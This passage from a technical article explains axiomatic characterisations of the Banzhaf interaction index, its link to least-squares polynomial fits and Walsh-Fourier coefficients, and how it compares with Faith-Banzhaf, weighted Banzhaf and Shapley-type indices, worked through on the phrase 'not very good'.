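The feature $j$ is always present in the game $v_{\cup j}$ and always absent in $v_{-j}$. In $v_{\cup j}$, $v(j)$ is subtracted from every score so that the empty coalition is still worth zero. The interaction of a group containing $j$ is thus the interaction of the other members when $j is always present minus their interaction when it is always absent. For "not" and "good", the interaction is the value of "good" with "not" minus its value without it, or $-3.5 - 5 = -8.5$. For the full phrase, the index of "very" and "good" is 1 with "not" and 2 without it, so the interaction of all three words is −1.

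They also give a version based on merging features. For a pair, the value of the merged feature must equal the value of $i$ when $j$ is absent, plus the value of $j$ when $i$ is absent, plus their interaction. The merged feature "not … good" has a Banzhaf value of −3.5. "Not" has a value of 0 when "good" is absent, and "good" has a value of 5 when "not" is absent, so the interaction is again $-3.5 - 0 - 5 = -8.5$. For larger groups, this version subtracts the interactions of all the smaller groups inside $S$, each taken with the remaining members absent. The two versions are equivalent given linearity, dummy and symmetry.

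The recursive axiom determines the weights for groups from the weights for single features. Removing $j$ from a pair leaves a single feature in two games with $n-1$ features each, so the pair's weights must be the weights of a single feature in a game of that size. Each further member removes one more feature, and in general

$$p_t^s(n) = p_t^1(n-s+1).$$

With the Banzhaf weights for single features, $p_t^1(n) = 1/2^{n-1}$, the right-hand side is $1/2^{n-s}$. The first characterisation is therefore that the Banzhaf interaction index is the only index that satisfies linearity, dummy, symmetry, the recursive axiom and 2-efficiency.

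Fujimoto and colleagues call the recursive axiom "rather technical" and "tailor-made". The complaint is fair, because the axiom requires the index to follow the same recursive rule as discrete derivatives, so the values of single features determine the values of groups. Fujimoto and colleagues point out that linearity, dummy and symmetry then matter only for single features. If the merged feature keeps the name of a member, as Casajus assumes, the theorem doesn't need linearity or symmetry, since the dummy axiom and 2-efficiency fix the values of single features and the recursive axiom extends them to groups.

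### Generalised 2-efficiency and the limit condition

The second characterisation by Grabisch and Roubens avoids recursion. Generalised 2-efficiency applies the merging rule to groups as well:

$$I(v, S \cup i) + I(v, S \cup j) = I(v_{[ij]}, S \cup [ij])$$

for every pair $ij$ and every set $S$ of other features. If $S$ is empty, this is ordinary 2-efficiency. If we merge "very" and "good" and take $S$ to be "not", the right-hand side is the joint effect of "not" and "very good", which is $-3 - 0 - 6 = -9$. The left-hand side is the index of "not" and "very" plus the index of "not" and "good", or $-0.5 - 8.5 = -9$.

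The limit condition requires the index of the group of all features to equal the group's only discrete derivative, $I(v,N) = \Delta_N v(\emptyset)$, since no other features remain to form a context. This fixes the scale of the index. Multiplying the score of every pair by 7 would preserve generalised 2-efficiency, but in a game with just "not" and "good" the pair would have an index of −56 instead of the −8 that the condition requires.

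According to their Theorem 4, the Banzhaf interaction index is the only index that satisfies linearity, dummy, symmetry, generalised 2-efficiency and the limit condition. The proof repeats the one for single features. For each group size $s$, the merging rule makes the weights equal and halves them with each additional feature. The limit condition sets the weight to 1 when $n = s$, so in general the weight is $1/2^{n-s}$.

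The two new axioms are stronger than they appear from this proof. Let $x_{12}$, $x_{13}$ and $x_{23}$ be the unknown scores of the three pairs in "not very good". Merging any two features leaves a game with two features, and the limit condition determines the score of that pair.

| Words merged | Joint effect of the two remaining features | Equation |
|---|---|---|
| not, very | −3 − 0 − 4 = −7 | $x_{13} + x_{23} = -7$ |
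| very, good | −3 − 0 − 6 = −9 | $x_{12} + x_{13} = -9$ |
| not, good | −3 + 4 − 0 = 1 | $x_{12} + x_{23} = 1$ |

The only solution is $x_{12} = -0.5$, $x_{13} = -8.5$ and $x_{23} = 1.5$, which are the Banzhaf scores. We didn't use linearity, the dummy axiom or symmetry. The same method works for groups of two or more features, in games with any number of features. Whenever at least one feature lies outside the group, mergers give three such equations for three groups of the same size, and the right-hand sides are known from games with one feature fewer.

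The method fails only for single features, because a game with two features has only one merger to determine two unknown values. The rule that gives every feature $v(N)/2^{n-1}$ is linear and symmetric, and it satisfies 2-efficiency and the limit condition. It would give each word in "not very good" a value of −0.75, even one with no effect on the score. The dummy axiom excludes this rule, and by Casajus's theorem, adding that axiom is enough to determine the values. Linearity and symmetry are therefore redundant in Theorem 4 as well.

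### Partnerships in place of recursion

Fujimoto and colleagues return to ordinary 2-efficiency and extend it to groups through partnerships, whose members have no effect unless all of them are present. Their reduced-partnership-consistency axiom requires that if $P$ is a partnership in $v$, then

$$I(v,P) = I(v_{[P]}, [P]).$$

If neither "top" nor "notch" affects a model without the other, then the interaction between them should equal the value that "top notch" would have as a single word. This is reasonable because the joint effect of a partnership in any context is $v(T \cup P) - v(T)$, the marginal contribution of the merged feature. (In the alternating sum that defines the joint effect, every term except the one for the whole of $P$ equals $v(T)$ up to sign, and the signs of those terms add up to −1.)

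The partnership-allocation axiom compares a partnership with its own members instead. It requires a number $\alpha_p$, which depends only on the size $p$ of the partnership, such that

$$I(v,P) = \alpha_p\, I(v,i) \quad \text{for every } i \in P.$$

Any index in the cardinal-probabilistic family calculates both $I(v,P)$ and $I(v,i)$ from the same contributions, $v(T \cup P) - v(T)$. Fujimoto and colleagues argue that the conversion from one to the other shouldn't depend on the game. Under the Banzhaf index, a member of the partnership makes a difference only if the other $p-1$ members are present, which has probability $1/2^{p-1}$. Therefore $I(v,i) = I(v,P)/2^{p-1}$, and $\alpha_p = 2^{p-1}$.

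Each axiom gives a uniqueness theorem for the Banzhaf interaction index:

- Theorem 4.6 uses additivity, monotonicity, k-monotonicity, dummy or dummy partnership, symmetry, 2-efficiency and reduced-partnership consistency.
- Theorem 4.7 uses additivity, monotonicity, k-monotonicity, dummy partnership, symmetry, 2-efficiency and partnership allocation.

Theorem 4.6 needs only the plain dummy axiom because consistency extends it to dummy partnerships. Merging a dummy partnership produces a dummy feature worth $v(P)$, so the partnership's index must also be $v(P)$. Partnership allocation, unlike consistency, doesn't fix the scale. The index that multiplies every pair's Banzhaf score by 7 satisfies partnership allocation with $\alpha_2 = 14$ instead of 2, so Theorem 4.7 needs the dummy partnership axiom to exclude that index.

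### The proof of Theorem 4.6

The first five axioms restrict the index to the cardinal-probabilistic family, in which the index of $S$ is an average of its discrete derivatives with weights $p_t^s(n)$. 2-efficiency then fixes the weights for single features at $1/2^{n-1}$, which Lemma C.2 proves using Grabisch and Roubens's argument.

Lemma C.3 shows that an index in the family satisfies the consistency axiom exactly when

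$$p_t^s(n) = p_t^1(n-s+1).$$

To see why, suppose that $S$ is a partnership in $v$. The index of $S$ averages the contributions $v(T \cup S) - v(T)$ with the weights $p_t^s(n)$. The value of the merged feature $[S]$ averages the same contributions, but with the weights for a single feature among the $n-s+1$ that remain after the merger. Consistency therefore requires

$$\sum_{T \subseteq N \setminus S} \big[p_t^s(n) - p_t^1(n-s+1)\big]\,\big[v(T \cup S) - v(T)\big] = 0$$

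in every game where $S$ is a partnership. One such game is $u_N$, in which $S$ contributes something only if all the other features are present. The sum then has a single term, so the two weights for the largest context must be equal. Next take $u_{T \cup S}$ for a context $T$ with one feature fewer. Only $T$ and the largest context contribute, and we already know that the weights for the largest context agree, so those for $T$ must agree as well. Working down to the empty context in this way gives the equality for every $t$. Conversely, if the weights agree then the sum is zero and the axiom holds.

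Combining the lemmas gives $p_t^s(n) = 1/2^{(n-s+1)-1} = 1/2^{n-s}$, the Banzhaf weights.

The proof of Theorem 4.7 is similar but uses the weights on Möbius coefficients. Let $q_t^s$ be the index of a group of $s$ features in the unanimity game on a larger group of $t$. The smaller group is a partnership in this game, so partnership allocation requires $q_t^s = \alpha_s q_t^1$. If the two groups are the same, the index is 1, which means that $\alpha_s = 1/q_s^1$. Under 2-efficiency the single-feature weights are $q_t^1 = 1/2^{t-1}$, and therefore

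$$q_t^s = \frac{q_t^1}{q_s^1} = \frac{2^{s-1}}{2^{t-1}} = \frac{1}{2^{t-s}}.$$

We can check both axioms in $u_{1234}$, where features 1 and 2 are a partnership. Merging them leaves a unanimity game on three features. The last two columns show the pair's index divided by the value of one member. Partnership allocation requires this ratio to be the same in both games.

| Index | Feature 1 | Pair {1,2} | [12] after merging | Ratio in $u_{1234}$ | Ratio in $u_{12}$ |
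|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Banzhaf | 1/8 | 1/4 | 1/4 | 2 | 2 |
| Shapley | 1/4 | 1/3 | 1/3 | 4/3 | 2 |
| Chaining | 1/4 | 1/2 | 1/3 | 2 | 2 |

The Banzhaf index satisfies both partnership axioms. The Shapley interaction index satisfies consistency but not allocation, and the chaining index satisfies allocation but not consistency. Fujimoto and colleagues show that replacing 2-efficiency with efficiency turns Theorem 4.6 into a characterisation of the Shapley interaction index and Theorem 4.7 into one of the chaining index. Anyone who accepts efficiency therefore has to choose between the partnership axioms, while under 2-efficiency both lead to the Banzhaf index.

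### What the consistency axiom gained

Lemma C.3 gives the same equation for the weights as the recursive axiom. Fujimoto and colleagues therefore conclude in Proposition 4.3 that, given linearity, dummy partnership and symmetry, the recursive axiom and reduced-partnership consistency are equivalent. Replacing one with the other doesn't change which indices satisfy the axioms.

The consistency axiom is easier to accept than the recursive axiom. The recursive axiom is a condition on every group in every game, and accepting it means agreeing in advance on how interactions of different sizes are related. The consistency axiom applies only to partnerships, where it is hard to see how the interaction could differ from the value of the merged feature. The game for "not very good" has no partnerships of two or more words, because "good" has an effect alone and "very" and "not" each affect "good"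 without the other. The axiom therefore doesn't apply to this game directly, and it determines the scores only because linearity carries the weights over from unanimity games. A reader who doubts linearity thus has more reason to object to this theorem than to the one with the recursive axiom.

The equivalence also shortens the list of axioms in Theorem 4.6. Monotonicity and k-monotonicity make the weights nonnegative and help derive linearity from additivity, but the equation for the weights doesn't depend on their signs. If we assume linearity instead of deriving it, it is enough to add dummy, symmetry, 2-efficiency and consistency. The resulting list is the first list of Grabisch and Roubens with one axiom replaced.

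Fujimoto and colleagues present the absence of recursion as the main feature of their new characterisations. For the Banzhaf index, however, the 1999 theorem with generalised 2-efficiency had already avoided recursion. Their approach improves on that theorem by no longer requiring the merging rule to hold for groups and by also covering the Shapley interaction index.

### Monotonicity in place of linearity

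Patel and colleagues keep symmetry, generalised 2-efficiency and the limit condition, but replace linearity and the dummy axiom with a monotonicity axiom of their own. It compares two games $v_1$ and $v_2$ on the same features, and it has two parts:

- If $\Delta_S v_1(T) \ge \Delta_S v_2(T)$ for every $T \subseteq N \setminus S$, with strict inequality for at least one $T$, then $I(v_1,S) > I(v_2,S)$.
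- If $\Delta_S v_1(T) = \Delta_S v_2(T)$ for every $T \subseteq N \setminus S$, then $I(v_1,S) = I(v_2,S)$.

This axiom differs from the monotonicity axiom of Fujimoto and colleagues, which concerns the values of single features in one monotone game. Patel and colleagues state in Theorem 1 that the Banzhaf interaction index is the only index that satisfies these four axioms.

Their proof writes a game as a weighted sum of unanimity games and proceeds by induction on the number of terms, without ever adding the indices of two games. The sentiment game is $4u_3 - 8u_{13} + 2u_{23} - u_{123}$. The terms $4u_3$ and $2u_{23}$ don't contribute to any joint effect of "not" and "good", so by the second part of the axiom we can drop them without changing the pair's index. In the remaining game, $-8u_{13} - u_{123}$, merging "not" and "very" leaves two features with a joint effect of −9. By generalised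 2-efficiency, this is the sum of the indices of "not, good" and "very, good". Only $-u_{123}$ affects the second pair, whose index is −1/2 by symmetry and another merger. The index of "not" and "good" is therefore $-9 + \tfrac12 = -8.5$.

Patel and colleagues consider monotonicity more natural than linearity for explaining models, as Anupam Datta, Shayak Sen and Yair Zick argued in 2016. Under monotonicity, if a set of features has a greater effect on one model's output than on another's, its score should be higher for the first model. Patel and colleagues give the example of the function $c\,x_1x_2x_3$ with a baseline of zero, at an input where all three features equal 1. The joint effect of features 1 and 2 is $c$ when the third feature is present and 0 otherwise, so their interaction should grow with $c$. The Banzhaf index of the pair is the average of these two effects, $c/2$, although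 the paper prints $c$. The Möbius index of the pair is zero for every $c$, which violates the first part of the axiom.

This argument supports the first part, but the uniqueness proof uses only the second. The second part extends Young's condition on marginal contributions, which Nowak had used for single players, to groups. It only requires that a group's index depend on the group's own joint effects and nothing else. The limit condition fixes only the score of the full set of features, although Patel and colleagues describe it as fixing the total influence that the index distributes among sets of features. For "not very good", the full set scores −1, while the scores of all seven groups add up to −11.25.

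The four axioms also imply linearity, since the only index that satisfies them is linear. Someone who wants a nonlinear score, such as a pair's largest joint effect over all contexts, therefore has to reject at least one of the four. Rejecting only monotonicity wouldn't be enough, because generalised 2-efficiency and the limit condition already determine the score of every group of two or more features.

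## How is the index related to polynomial approximations of the model?

The Banzhaf interaction index also solves a problem that involves no axioms about interaction. Suppose we want to replace a model's $2^n$ scores with a simpler formula that stays as close to them as possible. Let $x_i$ be 1 if feature $i$ is present and 0 if it is absent. A polynomial of degree 1 in these variables gives each feature a fixed effect, degree 2 adds an effect for each pair, and so on. (Powers such as $x_i^2$ are unnecessary because $x_i^2 = x_i$ when $x_i$ is 0 or 1.) The best fit of degree $k$ is the polynomial $q$ of degree at most $k$ that minimises

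$$\sum_{S \subseteq N} \big(v(S) - q(S)\big)^2,$$

where $q(S)$ is the polynomial's value for the coalition $S$. Every coalition counts equally in this sum.

In 1992, Hammer and Holzman solved the problem for degrees 1 and 2 in *Approximations of Pseudo-Boolean Functions; Applications to Game Theory*. (A pseudo-Boolean function assigns a number to every list of zeros and ones, so it is equivalent to a game.) They showed that the slopes of the best linear fit are the Banzhaf values. Grabisch and colleagues then solved it for every degree. In the best fit of degree $k$, the coefficient of each group of $k$ features is the group's Banzhaf interaction index.

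The linear case is older than its use in game theory. Hammer and Holzman point out that Coleman found the coefficients in 1961 for on-off functions used in designing electrical circuits, where engineers call them Chow parameters.

### Fitting "not very good"

The best linear fit for the three-word phrase is

$$1.75 - 4.25x_1 + 0.75x_2 + 0.75x_3,$$

and the best quadratic fit is

$$-0.125 + 0.25x_1 + 0.25x_2 + 4.25x_3 - 0.5x_1x_2 - 8.5x_1x_3 + 1.5x_2x_3.$$

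| Words kept | $v$ | Linear fit | Quadratic fit |
|---|---|---|---|
| (none) | 0 | 1.75 | −0.125 |
| not | 0 | −2.5 | 0.125 |
| very | 0 | 2.5 | 0.125 |
| good | 4 | 2.5 | 4.125 |
| not very | 0 | −1.75 | −0.125 |
| not … good | −4 | −1.75 | −4.125 |
| very good | 6 | 3.25 | 5.875 |
| not very good | −3 | −1 | −2.875 |

The linear fit is poor because it has to give "good" the same effect with and without "not". The quadratic fit misses every score by exactly 0.125.

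Hammer and Holzman give a short argument for why the linear slopes are Banzhaf values. The errors of the best fit must average zero, because otherwise changing its constant would improve it. Changing the slope of "not" only affects the coalitions that contain "not", so the errors must also average zero over those coalitions, and therefore over the coalitions without it. The fit thus has the same average as the model over each of these two groups. The difference between the two groups' averages is the slope of "not" in the fit and the average marginal contribution of "not" in the model.

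The linear fit gives 1.75 when no words are present and −1 for the full phrase, while the model gives 0 and −3. One can instead require the fit to match the model in these two cases. Hammer and Holzman show that this moves every slope by the same amount. Here each slope falls by 1/12, to −4.33, 0.67 and 0.67, which are the Shapley values. With four or more features, however, the coalitions generally need unequal weights for the fit to give the Shapley values.

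### Why the fit returns the Banzhaf scores

The general result follows from the expansion around the centre of the cube,

$$v(S) = \sum_{T \subseteq N} I_B(v,T) \prod_{i \in T}\left(x_i - \tfrac12\right),$$

in which each factor is $+\tfrac12$ if the feature is present and $-\tfrac12$ if it is absent. The products in this sum are orthogonal, meaning that if we multiply the products for two different groups and add up the results over all coalitions, the total is zero. To see this, take a feature that belongs to only one of the two groups. Adding it to a coalition or removing it reverses the sign of that group's product and leaves the other's unchanged, so the coalitions cancel in pairs.

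Because of orthogonality, we can choose the coefficient of each product separately. Write a candidate fit as $q = \sum_T c_T \prod_{i \in T}(x_i - \tfrac12)$, with $c_T = 0$ for groups of more than $k$ features. Its average squared error is then

$$\frac{1}{2^n}\sum_{S \subseteq N} \big(v(S)-q(S)\big)^2 = \sum_{T \subseteq N} \frac{\big(I_B(v,T) - c_T\big)^2}{4^t}.$$

The best choice is $c_T = I_B(v,T)$ for every group $T$ of up to $k$ features, so the best fit is the expansion without its terms above degree $k$. Grabisch and colleagues characterise this fit as the only polynomial of degree at most $k$ that has the same Banzhaf indices as the model for all groups of up to $k$ features, including the empty set.

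To read off the coefficients of the original variables, we have to multiply out the products. The product for "not" and "good", for example, is

$$\left(x_1 - \tfrac12\right)\left(x_3 - \tfrac12\right) = x_1x_3 - \tfrac12x_1 - \tfrac12x_3 + \tfrac14.$$

The product for a group of $k$ features contains one term of degree $k$, and its other terms have lower degree. In a fit of degree $k$, no other product contributes to that term, so its coefficient equals the group's Banzhaf index.

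The error formula also shows how much of the model's behaviour a fit captures. For the phrase, the linear fit has an average squared error of 4.69 and the quadratic fit 0.016. The scores have a variance of 9.48 over the eight coalitions, so the linear fit explains about 51% of the variance and the quadratic fit 99.8%.

Each group $S$ contributes $I_B(v,S)^2/4^s$ to the variance. The single word "not", with an index of −4.25, and the pair "not" and "good", with −8.5, each contribute 4.52, or about 48% of the total. The pair needs an index twice as large to contribute the same amount, because a product of two factors of size $\tfrac12$ varies half as much as a single factor. Comparing raw indices across group sizes therefore exaggerates the role of larger groups in the fit. *Weighted Banzhaf power and interaction indexes through weighted approximations of games* defines a normalised index that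 avoids this problem. With equal weights, it is $I_B(v,S)/(2^s\sigma)$, where $\sigma$ is the standard deviation of the model's scores. This is a correlation coefficient, so it lies between −1 and 1. It is −0.69 for both "not" and the pair. Multiplying all of a model's scores by a positive number doesn't change it, so it is suitable for comparing interactions across models.

The fitting approach also works when inputs can take any value between 0 and 1, rather than only marking a feature as present or absent. *Measuring the interactions among variables of functions over the unit hypercube* fits a multilinear polynomial to a function of this kind and uses the result to extend the Banzhaf interaction index to such functions.

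### The link to Walsh-Fourier coefficients

Computer scientists have long used nearly the same expansion under another name. For each group $S$, the parity function $\chi_S(T) = (-1)^{|S \cap T|}$ is 1 if the coalition $T$ contains an even number of the features in $S$, and −1 if it contains an odd number. These functions are also orthogonal, and every game is a weighted sum of them in exactly one way. The weights are the Walsh-Fourier coefficients,

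$$\hat v(S) = \frac{1}{2^n}\sum_{T \subseteq N} (-1)^{|S \cap T|}\, v(T).$$

Grabisch and Labreuche (2016), in *A note on the Sobol' indices and interactive criteria*, derive the relation

$$I_B(v,S) = (-2)^s\, \hat v(S).$$

This follows from the expansion around the centre, because $x_i - \tfrac12$ is $-\tfrac12$ times the parity function of the single feature $i$. "Not" has a coefficient of 2.125, which gives $-2 \times 2.125 = -4.25$. "Not" and "good" have −2.125, which gives $4 \times (-2.125) = -8.5$. (Authors who count a present feature as +1 and an absent one as −1 get $2^s$ instead of $(-2)^s$, so it is worth checking the convention before converting published coefficients.)

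Because of this relation, methods for estimating Fourier coefficients can also be used to estimate interaction scores. *SPEX* (2025), which explains large language models, lists formulas that convert its Fourier coefficients into Banzhaf, Shapley and other interaction scores.

Grabisch and Labreuche also connect the index to Sobol' indices, which statisticians use to divide a function's variance among its inputs and their combinations. If the $x_i$ are independent and uniformly distributed between 0 and 1, the group $S$ contributes $\hat v(S)^2/3^s$ to the variance of the multilinear extension. With inputs of only 0 or 1, "not" and the pair "not" and "good" contributed equally, but here they contribute 1.51 and 0.50. Intermediate values make interactions less important relative to single features. Squaring removes the sign, so the Sobol' indices don't show whether "good" and "not" reinforce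 or oppose each other.

### Lower-order coefficients and Faith-Banzhaf

The single-word coefficients in the quadratic fit are 0.25, 0.25 and 4.25, which are not the Banzhaf values. Increasing the degree changes the lower coefficients too:

| Term | Linear | Quadratic | Cubic (exact) |
|---|---|---|---|
| constant | 1.75 | −0.125 | 0 |
| not | −4.25 | 0.25 | 0 |
| very | 0.75 | 0.25 | 0 |
| good | 0.75 | 4.25 | 4 |
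| not, very | | −0.5 | 0 |
| not, good | | −8.5 | −8 |
| very, good | | 1.5 | 2 |
| not, very, good | | | −1 |

The Banzhaf indices are the top-degree coefficients in each column, and the last column contains the Möbius coefficients. For a fit of degree $k$, Grabisch and colleagues give the coefficient of any group $S$ with $s \le k$ as

$$a_k(S) = m(S) + (-1)^{k-s} \sum_{T \supset S,\; t > k} \binom{t-s-1}{k-s} \frac{1}{2^{t-s}}\, m(T).$$

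For "good" in the quadratic fit, this is $4 - \tfrac14 \times (-1) = 4.25$.

The Banzhaf value of "good" is its average effect over all contexts. The 4.25 is the quadratic fit's estimate of what "good" adds when there are no other words, with the pair terms accounting for the rest, so it is close to 4, the word's actual score on its own.

Tsai and colleagues defined a new index, Faith-Banzhaf, from the coefficients of the fit. The user chooses a maximum group size $\ell$, and the index gives every group of up to $\ell$ features its coefficient in the best fit of degree $\ell$, with all coalitions weighted equally. "Faith" stands for faithful, because the scores of all the groups inside a coalition, plus the constant, should approximate the model's score for that coalition. With $\ell = 2$, the scores for "not very good" add up to −2.875, close to the model's −3. Adding up the Banzhaf indices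 of single words and pairs in the same way gives −10.25.

Their Theorem 17 characterises Faith-Banzhaf among all indices that minimise a weighted squared error of this kind. They allow any positive weights for the coalitions, including infinite weights on the empty and full coalitions, which force an exact match there. For three or more features, equal weighting is the only choice that satisfies four axioms:

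- linearity;
- symmetry, in the sense of equal treatment of interchangeable features;
- dummy, in the version for null features;
- generalised 2-efficiency, but only for groups of the maximum size $\ell$.

The theorem needs no separate axiom to fix the scale, because the index is required to come from a fit. A fit of degree $\ell$ reproduces every unanimity game on up to $\ell$ features exactly, so the group's coefficient in its own unanimity game is always 1. For the Banzhaf index, the limit condition or the dummy partnership axiom fixes the scale.

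The restriction to the maximum size is necessary. Merging "very" and "good" leaves two features, so the fit with $\ell = 2$ is exact and gives the merged feature a score of 6. Before the merge, the two words have scores of 0.25 and 4.25, which add up to only 4.5. Lower-order scores also fail the monotonicity axiom of Fujimoto and colleagues. In the game $u_{123}$, adding a word never lowers the score, so an average of marginal contributions with nonnegative weights cannot be negative. But with $\ell = 2$, each single word has a Faith-Banzhaf score of −1/4.

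Tsai and colleagues nevertheless argue that Faith-Banzhaf is easier to interpret when we look at single features and pairs together. They consider 11 people working on a task that needs at least two of them. Each person contributes 1, but each pair loses 0.2 through poor cooperation, so the total is zero when all 11 take part and positive for any group of 2 to 10. The Banzhaf value of each person is 0.009, and the Banzhaf index of each pair is about −0.21. They think these scores could mislead readers into concluding that forming groups can only hurt. With $\ell = 2$, the Faith-Banzhaf scores for pairs are the same, but each person's score is 1.08, close to the actual contribution of 1.

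The criticism applies to anyone who adds up Banzhaf indices as if they were the coefficients of a polynomial in $x_i$. The value 0.009 is still correct as the average effect of adding one more person, given that people help small groups and harm large ones. The coefficients of the best quadratic fit are the Banzhaf indices when it is written in terms of $x_i - \tfrac12$, and the Faith-Banzhaf scores when it is written in terms of $x_i$. A user can therefore convert either set of scores into the other without running the model again, as long as the set includes all groups up to the maximum size.

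A practical advantage of the Banzhaf index is that a group's score doesn't depend on the maximum group size. Faith-Banzhaf scores can change with that maximum, so an analyst who reports them for single words and then decides to include pairs has to replace the scores already reported. The score for "not", for example, would change from −4.25 to 0.25.

### Does equal weighting favour half-masked inputs?

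Weighting all coalitions equally puts most of the weight on inputs that are about half masked, and increasingly so as the input gets longer. With 100 features, about 96% of all coalitions contain between 40 and 60 of them, and fewer than one in ten quadrillion contain 90 or more. A least-squares fit can therefore have large errors on the few coalitions near the complete input if this reduces its errors on the many that are about half masked.

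This is a serious objection when the aim is to explain a prediction for a complete text. A passage with every second word missing is unlike anything the model normally receives, and the model's output on it may have little to do with how it processes the original. The objection is weaker in data valuation, because a model trained on half of the data is an ordinary model.

The problem is also larger when an effect varies more with context. The joint effect of "not" and "good" is either −8 or −9, so the weights hardly matter. But "good" adds 4 on its own and −3 when both other words are present, so its Banzhaf value of 0.75 is a poor estimate of its effect in the full phrase.

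Giving every feature its own uniformly random probability of being present doesn't change the index. It also doesn't make coalitions any less likely to be half masked, because each feature is still present half of the time, independently of the others. If all features instead share one such probability, which leads to the Shapley interaction index, an integral in *Quadrature-TreeSHAP* implies that every coalition size is equally likely. With 100 features, only about 21% of the weight then falls on sizes 40 to 60.

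### The weighted Banzhaf index

A more direct remedy is to make features more likely to be present, as the weighted Banzhaf index allows. *Weighted Banzhaf power and interaction indexes through weighted approximations of games* derives this index from a fit. If each feature $i$ is present with a probability $p_i$ strictly between 0 and 1, the fit weights each coalition by its probability of forming,

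$$w(S) = \prod_{i \in S} p_i \prod_{i \notin S} (1 - p_i).$$

The weighted Banzhaf index of $S$, written $I_{B,p}(v,S)$, is the coefficient of $S$ in the best fit of degree $s$ under these weights. The derivation is the same as before, except that the orthogonal products use $x_i - p_i$ instead of $x_i - \tfrac12$, and the coefficient is again an expected joint effect.

With 100 features and $p_i = 0.9$ for all of them, a coalition contains 90 features on average, with a standard deviation of 3. For the three-word phrase, the scores change as follows when all words have the same probability $p$:

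| Words | $p = 0.5$ | $p = 0.8$ | $p$ close to 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| not | −4.25 | −7.04 | −9 |
| very | 0.75 | 0.96 | 1 |
| good | 0.75 | −1.44 | −3 |
| not, very | −0.5 | −0.8 | −1 |
| not, good | −8.5 | −8.8 | −9 |
| very, good | 1.5 | 1.2 | 1 |

"Good" becomes negative because "not" is now usually present to reverse it. The best linear fit with $p = 0.8$ gives the full phrase a score of −2.66, much closer to −3 than the unweighted fit's −1. But when no words are present, it gives 4.86 instead of the correct score of 0.

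We can also get these scores from the complete list of Banzhaf indices by setting $x = p$ in the conversion formula for the cardinal-probabilistic family. With $p = 0.8$, the score of "good" is $0.75 + 0.3 \times (-8.5 + 1.5) + 0.09 \times (-1) = -1.44$. But nobody computes the complete list for long inputs, and leaving out larger groups introduces an error that grows as $p$ moves away from one half.

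The weighted index satisfies linearity and the dummy axiom, but it violates symmetry whenever the probabilities are unequal. In the unanimity game $u_{ij}$, the value of $i$ is $p_j$ and the value of $j$ is $p_i$, so symmetry requires $p_i = p_j$ for every pair.

With a common $p$ other than one half, the index also loses 2-efficiency. In $u_{ij}$ each feature has a value of $p$, but the merged feature has a value of 1, and $2p = 1$ only if $p = \tfrac12$. Writing a game as a sum of unanimity games gives the size of the discrepancy in general:

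$$I_{B,p}(v,i) + I_{B,p}(v,j) - I_{B,p}(v_{[ij]},[ij]) = (2p-1)\, I_{B,p}(v,ij).$$

For "very" and "good" with $p = 0.8$, the separate values add up to −0.48, while the merged feature's value is −1.2. The difference is 0.72, which is 0.6 times the pair's score of 1.2. Generalised 2-efficiency fails in the same way, and the difference is proportional to the index of the larger group that contains both features.

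Of the other axioms that helped single out the Banzhaf index, only the merging rules require the probability $p$ to be one half. The recursive axiom and reduced-partnership consistency still hold for other values because the weight of a context, $p^t(1-p)^{n-s-t}$, depends only on its size $t$ and on the number of features outside the group. Partnership allocation holds with a factor of $1/p^{s-1}$ instead of $2^{s-1}$. The limit condition and the monotonicity axiom of Patel and colleagues also hold.

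Tsai and colleagues reach a similar conclusion by starting from the fit. In their Theorem 16, they find that if all weights are finite, linearity, symmetry and the null version of the dummy axiom leave only two free numbers in the weighting: the probability $a$ that a given feature is present and the probability $b$ that two given features are both present. Independent features with a common probability correspond to $b = a^2$, and generalised 2-efficiency then selects $a = \tfrac12$ and $b = \tfrac14$.

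The case for equal weighting thus depends on how much it matters that scores add up when two features merge. This property is useful when the division into features is arbitrary, as with a tokeniser's pieces. If the features are fixed, such as the columns of a table, and the explanation concerns a complete input, a higher $p$ is easier to defend. No axiom discussed so far determines which $p$ to choose instead of one half. The choice can reverse the sign of a score, as it does for "good", so anyone who reports weighted scores should also report $p$.

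## How does it differ from Shapley-type interaction values?

The Shapley interaction index avoids choosing a single probability $p$ by averaging over all values of $p$ between 0 and 1. As a result, every size of context has the same total weight, and contexts of equal size share it equally:

$$I_{Sh}(v,S) = \frac{1}{n-s+1} \sum_{T \subseteq N \setminus S} \binom{n-s}{t}^{-1} \Delta_S v(T).$$

For a single feature, the Shapley interaction index is the Shapley value. *The Shapley Taylor Interaction Index* describes an equivalent procedure for groups, which merges the members of $S$ into one artificial player, has all the players arrive in random order, and takes the joint effect of $S$ in the context of those who arrived before it.

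Grabisch and Roubens characterise the Shapley interaction index with the same recursive approach as the Banzhaf index, except that efficiency replaces 2-efficiency. The values of the single features therefore add up to $v(N)$, but the index does not satisfy the merging rules. In the unanimity game $u_{1234}$, for example, the pairs {1,3} and {2,3} each score 1/3. Merging features 1 and 2 leaves a unanimity game on three features, where the pair of the merged feature and feature 3 scores 1/2 instead of the sum of the original scores, 2/3.

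In two newer indices, Shapley-Taylor and Faith-Shap, the scores of single features and groups must together add up to $v(N)$. Supporters of these indices and supporters of the older ones disagree mainly about whether an interaction index should meet this requirement.

### Which groups and contexts count

The Banzhaf index weights a Möbius coefficient $m(T)$ by $1/2^{t-s}$, and the Shapley index weights it by $1/(t-s+1)$. These weights differ once $T$ has at least two features beyond $S$. For example, an effect that needs twelve words at once adds 1/11 of its size to the Shapley score of each pair of those words, but only 1/1024 to the Banzhaf score.

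The comparison can go the other way when a model responds to the absence of features, as decision trees do. Suppose a model adds 1 to its output only when all of $S$ is present, $a$ other features are also present, and $b$ further features are absent. The closed forms that Thies and colleagues give for trees imply that this condition contributes

$$\frac{1}{2^{a+b}} \quad \text{(Banzhaf)} \qquad \text{and} \qquad \frac{1}{(a+b+1)\binom{a+b}{a}} \quad \text{(Shapley)}$$

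to the score of $S$. Each number is the probability that a random context meets the condition. If ten other features must be present, the contributions are again 1/1024 and 1/11. But if five must be present and five absent, they are 1/1024 and 1/2772, so the Banzhaf index now gives the condition more weight. Equal weighting favours effects that appear in half-masked inputs, and the Shapley weights favour effects that appear when nearly everything or nearly nothing is present.

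In a text of 20 words, the Shapley interaction index gives a pair's joint effect in the complete text a weight of 1/19, while the Banzhaf index gives it 1/262,144. This is a reason to prefer the Shapley weights for anyone worried about how the model behaves on half-masked text, although the Shapley index also gives a weight of 1/19 to the pair's joint effect when all 18 other words are missing.

### The Shapley-Taylor index

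The Shapley-Taylor index needs a maximum group size $\ell$, and it treats groups of that size differently from smaller ones:

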